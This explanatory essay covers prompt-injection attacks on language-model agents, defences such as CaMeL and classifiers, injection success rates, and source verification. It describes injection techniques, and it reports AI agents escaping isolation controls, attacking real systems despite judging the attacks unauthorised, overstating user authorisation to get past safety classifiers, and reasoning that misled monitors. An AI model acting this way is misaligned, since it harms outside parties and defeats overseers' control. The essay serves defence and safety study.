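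Checking a camera against a different kind of sensor avoids part of the problem. An altered image may hide a lorry from a driverless car's camera, but the car's radar will still register it. Radar cannot read a speed limit, though, so to catch a doctored speed sign, the car would need another source, such as a map that lists the road's limit.

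## How should a language-model agent treat what tools, web pages and other agents tell it?

The text a language-model agent reads can contain instructions, so the agent has to judge separately whether a text is true and whether it has the authority to direct the agent's actions. A correct train timetable has no such authority, while a user entitled to give the agent orders may still get a date wrong. The agent can use evidence to check whether a text is true, but whether it may follow the text's instructions depends on *provenance*, meaning where the text came from and who could have altered it on the way.

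### One line in an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's emails about a picnic. One email gives the time and place but also contains a prompt injection, an instruction for any assistant summarising it to write in rhyme. The sender is not the agent's user, so the agent should write an ordinary summary and perhaps mention the odd request.

A sender could use the same trick to ask for the user's other emails, which would be harmful in a way that a poem is not. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the risk to agents having access to a user's private data while also having to read text from untrusted sources.

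The request for rhyme is easy to spot, but a serious attacker would write something that fits the context. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many successful injections were not obviously harmful. A common technique was to present the unwanted action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Attackers can easily sound reasonable, and if forged and genuine notes sound equally reasonable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tone should not change the agent's estimate of whether a note is genuine. The agent should treat an odd request as a warning sign, but count the absence of one as only very weak evidence of safety.

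### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to treat instructions differently according to their source. Typically, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools and web pages has no authority. In training, the model gets a task along with a document that contains a competing instruction, and it is rewarded for finishing the task and ignoring the instruction. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the model learns only a tendency to ignore such instructions, so it may still follow some of them.

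A model that resists a fixed list of attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks tailored to it. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained in this way, failed against only 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. When Nasr and colleagues searched for wording that worked against this particular model, its failure rate rose to 96%.

Researchers tested new attacks on twelve published defences, including warnings in the prompt, trained models, input filters and hidden test signals. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In the new attacks, a program or a person proposed some text, saw how the system responded, and revised the text repeatedly. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. People did better than programs. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%,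 while the participants in a public contest together succeeded in all of them.

These figures are for a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large computing budget and many attempts, and sometimes showed the attacker the defence's internal scores, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A stranger who sends a single email has far fewer of these advantages. Two of the twelve defences were also aimed mainly at *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the attacker. But the results still seriously undermine the original claims, because the designers had mostly tested their defences against attacks other people had written for other systems.

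Nasr and colleagues see promise in training that keeps generating new attacks against the current version of the model. In work on images, this was the only training that produced real robustness, and even then it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Screening the text first

A separate classifier can read each incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. It is easy to add because the main model stays the same. Google (2025) uses such classifiers as one of several defenses in Gemini, along with removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm some actions. Asking for confirmation causes the same alarm fatigue described earlier in remote operators.

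Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers and found that attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless text, and these classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences. For instance, an article about prompt injection may contain the phrases a classifier has learned to block. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

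### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the text

Training and screening are meant to keep the model from being fooled, while CaMeL, the system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), limits what can happen when it is. CaMeL builds on a pattern by the programmer Simon Willison that divides the work between two models. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the pattern, a privileged model plans the task and issues the tool calls but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but can only return values.

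Suppose a user writes, "Email the budget to Bob. His address is in the meeting notes." Anyone who attended the meeting can edit the notes. In outline, CaMeL works like this:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts Bob's address, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It opens the notes and attaches a label recording where they came from and who may read them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls such labels *capabilities*.
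3. The quarantined model reads the notes and has to return an email address. If someone has added a line asking it to delete the user's calendar, nothing happens, because this model has no tools and the program contains no such step.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that checks the labels. If the address belongs to someone who may not read the budget, the policy blocks the email.

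The last step is needed because an attacker might leave the plan alone but change the address, so that the one email the privileged model planned goes to the wrong person. The policy catches this only if its rules are right. If the attacker substitutes the address of a colleague who is allowed to read the budget, the email goes through.

CaMeL therefore controls what a text can make the agent do, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, an attacker could still have made the summary false. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same point about the two-model pattern, in which an injection can corrupt an answer but can't add a request.

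The protection of the plan also depends on untrusted text never determining which step comes next. A program that says "if the notes mention a delay, email the whole team" breaks this condition, because anyone who can edit the notes can trigger the email. Labels that track only copied data have a related weakness. Suppose the program sends an outsider the word "yes" if the notes mention redundancies and "no" if they don't. Both words come from the program, so the system would let them out, and the outsider would learn whether the notes mention redundancies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that such labels leak information. It also notes that CaMeL's designers argued for its security from the design but did not prove it.

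### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some tasks are hard to plan without seeing the data they depend on. If a user says "do whatever Alice's email asks", the privileged model can't write the program without knowing what Alice asked for. Designers can loosen the rules for such cases, but *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that a reviewer should examine these exceptions, and that the guarantee holds only where the system tracks labels.

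Results outside AgentDojo are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, a system that restricts which actions an agent may take. It ran five models on 200 combinations of attack and task under each control. In nine of the ten comparisons, the uncertainty range overlapped the undefended agent's. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with data, while the CaMeL-style control reduced it less.

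This does not refute CaMeL, because INFUSE's conclusions apply only to versions adapted for agents that work through a *shell*, where they type commands to the operating system. Such controls are difficult to apply in a shell because one tool can do almost anything, so permission to use it permits a great deal. With 200 cases per setting, the test could also have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

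Meta-SecAlign, the trained model that Nasr and colleagues had broken, was the only added defence that clearly helped in INFUSE. The two results are compatible because INFUSE took its attacks from a prepared list, whereas Nasr and colleagues wrote theirs to defeat the model. Training can therefore stop many attacks prepared for general use and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

### The injection rates of 2026

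Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their own models, and these rates fell sharply during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure is equivalent to the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports those for Claude Opus 5.

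| Model and month | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
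| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

A browser agent running Opus 5 also withstood the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, though if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark.

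The rows can't be ranked against each other because each test counts something different. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on where it was working. Repeated attempts also raise the rate, but more slowly than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. With a 17.8% chance per attempt on the graphical interface, attackers would then have reached 79% after eight attempts, not 200. Some scenarios must have been easy to break and others very hard, so repeating an attack mostly helps where the agent is already weak.

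The results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models. That training resembles the continuous training that Nasr and colleagues consider promising, and it may be why the rate fell 18-fold from one model to the next. But a model trained against GPT-Red may do worse against a different attacker.

In a three-week contest, the security company Gray Swan had 464 people make more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so these rates leave out attacks that a user could have noticed from the agent's answer, perhaps too late to undo the damage.

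Even at the 0.21% success rate in OpenAI's test, an attacker who makes 1,000 similar attempts can expect about two successes. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that engineers must keep working on indirect prompt injection. A 0.21% rate may be acceptable for an agent that only drafts summaries, but it is too high for one that can transfer money after reading pages anyone can edit. For that agent, a CaMeL-style limit is worth some lost convenience.

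### Tools that are wrong without warning

A tool can also return a wrong result when nobody is attacking. Defences against injection don't catch this, because a wrong number contains no instruction, so CaMeL would label the number correctly and pass it on.

An agent's suspicion is weak evidence of an error at the rates Kraishan measured for plausible wrong values and false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tasks contain a silent error. The agent would flag about 29 of those 50, along with about 255 of the 950 tasks without one. A flag therefore raises the chance of an error from 5% to only about 10%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 3%.

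An agent with this record should not discard a result just because it looks wrong, or accept one just because it looks right. It should run a check that would come out differently if the tool had failed:

| Silent error | What the agent receives | A check it can run |
|---|---|---|
| The database returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records | 1,000 complete records | Ask the database for the total |
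| A program mixes up miles and kilometres | A plausible distance | Run it on a route of known length |
| The search tool returns old copies of pages | A well-written page | Search for something that changed last week |
| An email fails after the tool has reported success | A confirmation | Look for it in the sent folder |

The check must not depend on the part that failed. For example, counting the records that arrived will give 1,000 whether or not any are missing. When an independent check takes little effort, the agent should run it every time, because if it checked only when suspicious, it would miss 21 of the 50 errors. A failed check should automatically stop the task or trigger another measurement, because agents often notice a conflict and use the wrong number anyway.

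### When ten pages are one source

If no direct check is available, an agent may look for other pages with the same information. Suppose it wants to know whether a museum closes at 5 or 6, and has no reason to favour either time. Each travel site is right 90% of the time, and every site the agent finds lists 6. The table shows the chance that the sites are wrong.

| Sites that agree | All researched it separately | Even chance that all copied one source | All copied one source |
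|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 7.4% | 10% |

If each site is wrong 10% of the time and there is an even chance that the sites copied each other, three agreeing sites are about 40 times more likely to be wrong than three agreeing sites that worked independently. Ten agreeing sites are slightly less convincing than three, because ten independent sites usually wouldn't all agree, so their agreement suggests copying.

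To corroborate a claim, the agent needs a source with a separate origin. Sites that share an unusual phrase, a spelling mistake or a citation probably have a common origin, and the agent should count them as one source. In this case, the museum's own website would be independent of the directory that the travel sites copied.

The agent must also get the information by a separate route, not through the same search tool. It has to choose that route itself, because an attacker can easily supply a "verification" link to a second forged page.

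Best of all is a check that the agent can run for itself, such as asking the museum's booking system for a ticket at 5:30. Each step catches errors that the previous one misses:

| What is wrong | Another travel site | Museum's website, through the same search tool | Museum's website, opened directly | Booking system, opened directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The directory is out of date | Probably misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
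| The search tool alters the closing time | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The museum forgot to update its website | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |

The booking system can also be misleading, since the 5:30 tickets may have sold out. An agent with little time can rely on the museum's website for a closing time, but it should check other sources before it cancels a flight.

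### Messages from other agents

Agents that work in teams can accidentally make one source look like several. Suppose agent A reads a mistaken page and tells B and C, and both report to D. D then has two matching reports but only one page's worth of evidence. If B and C run on similar models, they may also make the same mistakes, as the earlier comparison of models' errors showed. D can avoid counting the page twice only if every message includes its original source.

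The label on a text should also stay with it when an agent rewrites it. If agent A summarises a web page, other agents should trust the summary no more than the page. Otherwise an injected instruction could gain authority just by passing through another agent.

Claims about permission need the same care. When one agent tells a second that the user has approved a deletion, the second has only that report, which may be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In internal monitoring, Anthropic also found cases of the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts these and similar cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean dozens per million. Before a deletion or a payment, the second agent should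 therefore check the user's own words in a record that the first agent cannot edit, or ask the user.

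## Do language models reject true reports that surprise them?

Yes, chatbots have denied major news that broke after their training, and at least one agent explained away repeated signs that it was attacking real systems. But language models also believe convincing false documents too readily. A model is most likely to deny a true report when it has only its memory and a user's claim to rely on, and most likely to believe a false one when it appears in a well-written text.

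### Why a true report can look false

A language model learns from text written up to some date, its *training cutoff*, but people use it for months or years afterwards. A true report of a later event matches nothing in that text, so training alone gives the model no way to distinguish the report from a mistake, a piece of fiction or a trick.

A model's lack of memory of an event is evidence against the event only if it would have happened before the model's training cutoff. A model with training data up to January 2025 should remember the capture of a president in 2023. It will have no memory of a capture in 2026 whether or not one took place, so the missing memory should leave the odds unchanged. A model that denies the 2026 capture because it has no memory of it is treating its training cutoff as today's date.

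A Kalman filter avoids the equivalent mistake by increasing its uncertainty in every cycle without a reading. A language model has no such step. Its stored knowledge stays fixed after training, and it can work out how old that knowledge is only if its input indicates the date. Suppose a country changes its leader once every five years on average, at random times. The model's stored answer for who leads the country then has an 18% chance of being out of date one year after the training cutoff, and a 33% chance after two.

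A sudden event is harder to anticipate, but a question about it is evidence that it happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a particular president having been captured since the cutoff are 1 to 1,000. If it has happened, users ask why in one conversation in 1,000, compared with one in 10 million if it hasn't, because people who make up false premises have many others to choose from. The likelihood ratio is 10,000, so the question moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the capture. The ratio would be much smaller if pranksters or testers often asked that particular question, but the model would still have good reason to search before answering.

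### Denials of news and dates

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had done so. According to WIRED's description, quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. The chatbots received only a question that took the event for granted, without a news report.

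According to WIRED's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that the invasion and capture had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then ran a search, listed ten news sources and summarized the events correctly. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and did not correct itself. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT attributed the user's supposed confusion to things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Google's chatbot did not.

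ChatGPT's answer would have been correct a few days earlier, when the question's premise was still false. The wording of the question could not show whether the premise had since become true, so the chatbot had to search to find out. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) says that such tools can in theory answer questions about breaking news but may not be optimised for it. Perplexity also failed, which suggests that having a search engine is not enough. However, one question to each chatbot is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the first hours of a news story are an unusually hard test.

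That excuse does not apply to a case from April described in Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*. The writer reports that ChatGPT named Eric Adams as the mayor of New York 111 days after Zohran Mamdani had taken office. The writer gave it the new mayor's name and the date he was sworn in, and ChatGPT repeated its answer. Users are often wrong, so a user's correction is weak evidence. But the date alone should have raised doubts, because New York elects its mayor every four years and a new term began on 1 January 2026.

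Google's Gemini 3 also rejected a true report of the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to the model in November 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. When he told it the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It accepted the date once it had live information, and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock" (BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*).

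A model's disbelief is harder to notice when it still does the task. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case where Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model thought it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. It then went on to edit the style. This does little harm in copy-editing, but a model that mistakes a true report for fiction has no reason to check the facts or warn anyone about what the report describes.

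In all these cases the report was right and the expectation was wrong, as with HAKUTO-R's rangefinder. The chatbots that recovered did so because they got a second report from a source other than the user.

### When a document contradicts memory

Researchers call a clash between a model's memory and the text in front of it a *context-memory conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between documents and from conflicts within the model's memory, where the answer changes with the wording of the question. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a question the model can answer from memory, then ask it again alongside a passage that gives a different answer.

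Studies differ widely on how often language models stick to their memory when a passage contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped the name in a passage for another, and models answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, the passages were fluent arguments for a false answer, and models gave that answer 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, models fell back on memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap between the first two results to the quality of the evidence. That is plausible, since a swapped name may clash with the rest of its passage, but the models also changed in the three years between the studies.

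When passages disagree, models tend to favour the one that matches their memory. This is a problem for an agent that searches the web soon after an event, because most of the pages it finds will be old. Those pages will match the model's memory, which is also old, so the model will tend to favour them over the one page that is up to date.

The model's confidence and the size of the discrepancy also matter. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the best-known early test, altered the answers in documents by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. The six models tested adopted a wrong answer over a correct memory more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more often when they were unsure of their original answer. Those models are now obsolete, but *Task Matters* (2025) also finds that models rely more on memory when a passage is less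 plausible.

That habit protects a model from a document that gives a drug dose a hundred times too high, but it also makes the model more likely to reject true reports that surprise it, because they seem implausible too. It offers less protection against a competent forger, who will keep the lie small enough to seem plausible, as the altimeter forger did by keeping every reading inside the gate.

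Whether a model should follow the passage depends on the task. A model that summarises an article should report what the article states, even if the article is wrong, while a model that answers a factual question should not let a false passage override what it knows. *Task Matters* tested both kinds of task and found that conflict between the passage and the model's memory hurt performance on each. Models drew on memory when the task called for the passage, and vice versa. *Three Regimes* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also received a plausible passage with a false answer.

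The models in these experiments had a document, whereas ChatGPT had only a user's unsupported premise, which may explain why the experiments seem to contradict the chatbots' denials about Maduro. Claude changed its answer as soon as its search returned news stories. Searching therefore corrects many denials, but it also exposes the model to planted pages, whose claims agents adopted about three quarters of the time in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

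### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A model can also be wrong about its whole situation. Developers test agents in artificial environments full of realistic detail, so an agent that notices something odd has some reason to suspect a test. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The published accounts differ on whether the agents took their targets to be part of the exercise:

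| Agents | How they could reach outside systems | What they wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | They got around the controls meant to isolate them | Real, and outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Access left open by mistake | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Access left open by mistake | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Access left open by mistake | Simulated at first, later real |
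| Agents in a British government test, mostly Mythos 5 | Access open by design | Mixed |

The agents in OpenAI's case read their situation correctly and went ahead with the attack anyway, so a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation does not explain what they did, and better judgement about observations would not have stopped them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

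Anthropic's case is less clear because the false report came from Claude's prompts, the source it had most reason to trust, and the true ones came from the network. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Mythos 5, for example, published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. It had written earlier that this would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was simulated. Part of its evidence was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was correct, and Gemini 3 had also taken a correct date as a sign of fakery.

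In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It now describes two faults: recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the network responses from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 recognised them as real in 1% of its actions, attributed them to the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%. Some of this gap is justified, because the copies had not seen the prompt, which said that everything was simulated, and such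 a statement is a good reason to doubt that a system is real. But enough evidence to the contrary should override it.

An agent can go wrong by explaining away each piece of evidence separately. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the internet is real, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds should be about 10 to 1 that it is real. If the agent explains away each sign and returns to its starting odds before considering the next, its odds never rise above 1 to 50. In practice, the signs would not be fully independent, because a careful simulation gets many details right at once, so ten of them should leave the odds below 10 to 1.

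Anthropic's other experiment casts doubt on whether the belief mattered. Researchers edited the incident transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 from points within it. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had sometimes responded to signs that the systems were real by noting that its next step would work either way. Analyses of its internal activity weakly suggest that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

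The other two Claude models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real, as a careful agent should, but concluded that it was looking at a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped, though this may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

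The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Its *Incident Report* says AISI cannot yet be certain how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes one agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent thought it "more likely that we're actually in 2026" and that the website it was using was real, and it carried on.

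Even a sincere belief that the systems were simulated would not have justified these attacks. Suppose an attack on a real system does 1,000 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good. The agent should then stop if the chance that the system is real exceeds 1 in 1,001, so being 99% sure that it is simulated is far from enough. If agents treated every test as real, some tests would be useless, but testers can fix that by stating which systems are in scope, which Anthropic's prompts had not done.

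A model's mistaken account can also mislead whatever supervises it. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checked the network traffic first would at least have had evidence the model had not already interpreted.

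### Does correcting one mistake worsen the other?

If a model cannot tell true surprises from false ones, making it more sceptical will reduce one error and increase the other. Which change is larger depends on what it reads. Suppose it meets 1,000 passages that contradict its memory:

| Passages | Model accepts 96% of them | Model accepts half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 900 true, 100 false | Rejects 36 true, accepts 96 false | Rejects 450 true, accepts 50 false |
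| 100 true, 900 false | Rejects 4 true, accepts 864 false | Rejects 50 true, accepts 450 false |

Scepticism hurts in the first row and helps in the second. The first row becomes more realistic as a model ages, because more of the passages that contradict the model will be true updates. A level of suspicion that suits a model at release may therefore be too high two years later.

A sceptical prompt had this double effect in the search tests by Yang and colleagues, but there is much less evidence about training. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether Gemini's disbelief is a side effect of training it to resist prompt injection, since attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation. This is plausible, but it is a guess by someone outside Google. Researchers could test it directly by training one copy of a model to resist prompt injection,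 omitting that training for another copy, and comparing how often each denies true news.

Research on models' internal workings suggests that no single setting controls the balance between memory and the supplied text. Early work identified *attention heads*, small components that pass information between words, that seemed to promote one or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* describes later experiments in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and in which the combined effect of several adjustments differed from the sum of their separate effects. Training might therefore reduce one mistake without increasing the other, but developers have to measure both to find out.

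Anthropic's results are somewhat encouraging. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had kept separate, and its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, these two models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do on the real internet. It also did not measure whether they had become easier to fool with false documents.

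The OpenAI incident shows why that needs measuring. The agents correctly judged their attack to be out of scope, but they were credulous about other things. Some had read a published description of the test's scoring and believed that a correct answer was not enough to pass, so they kept up the attack for days. OpenAI was using a different scorer, which would have accepted the answer they already had. The agents also did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One paused because it recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm, and another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.
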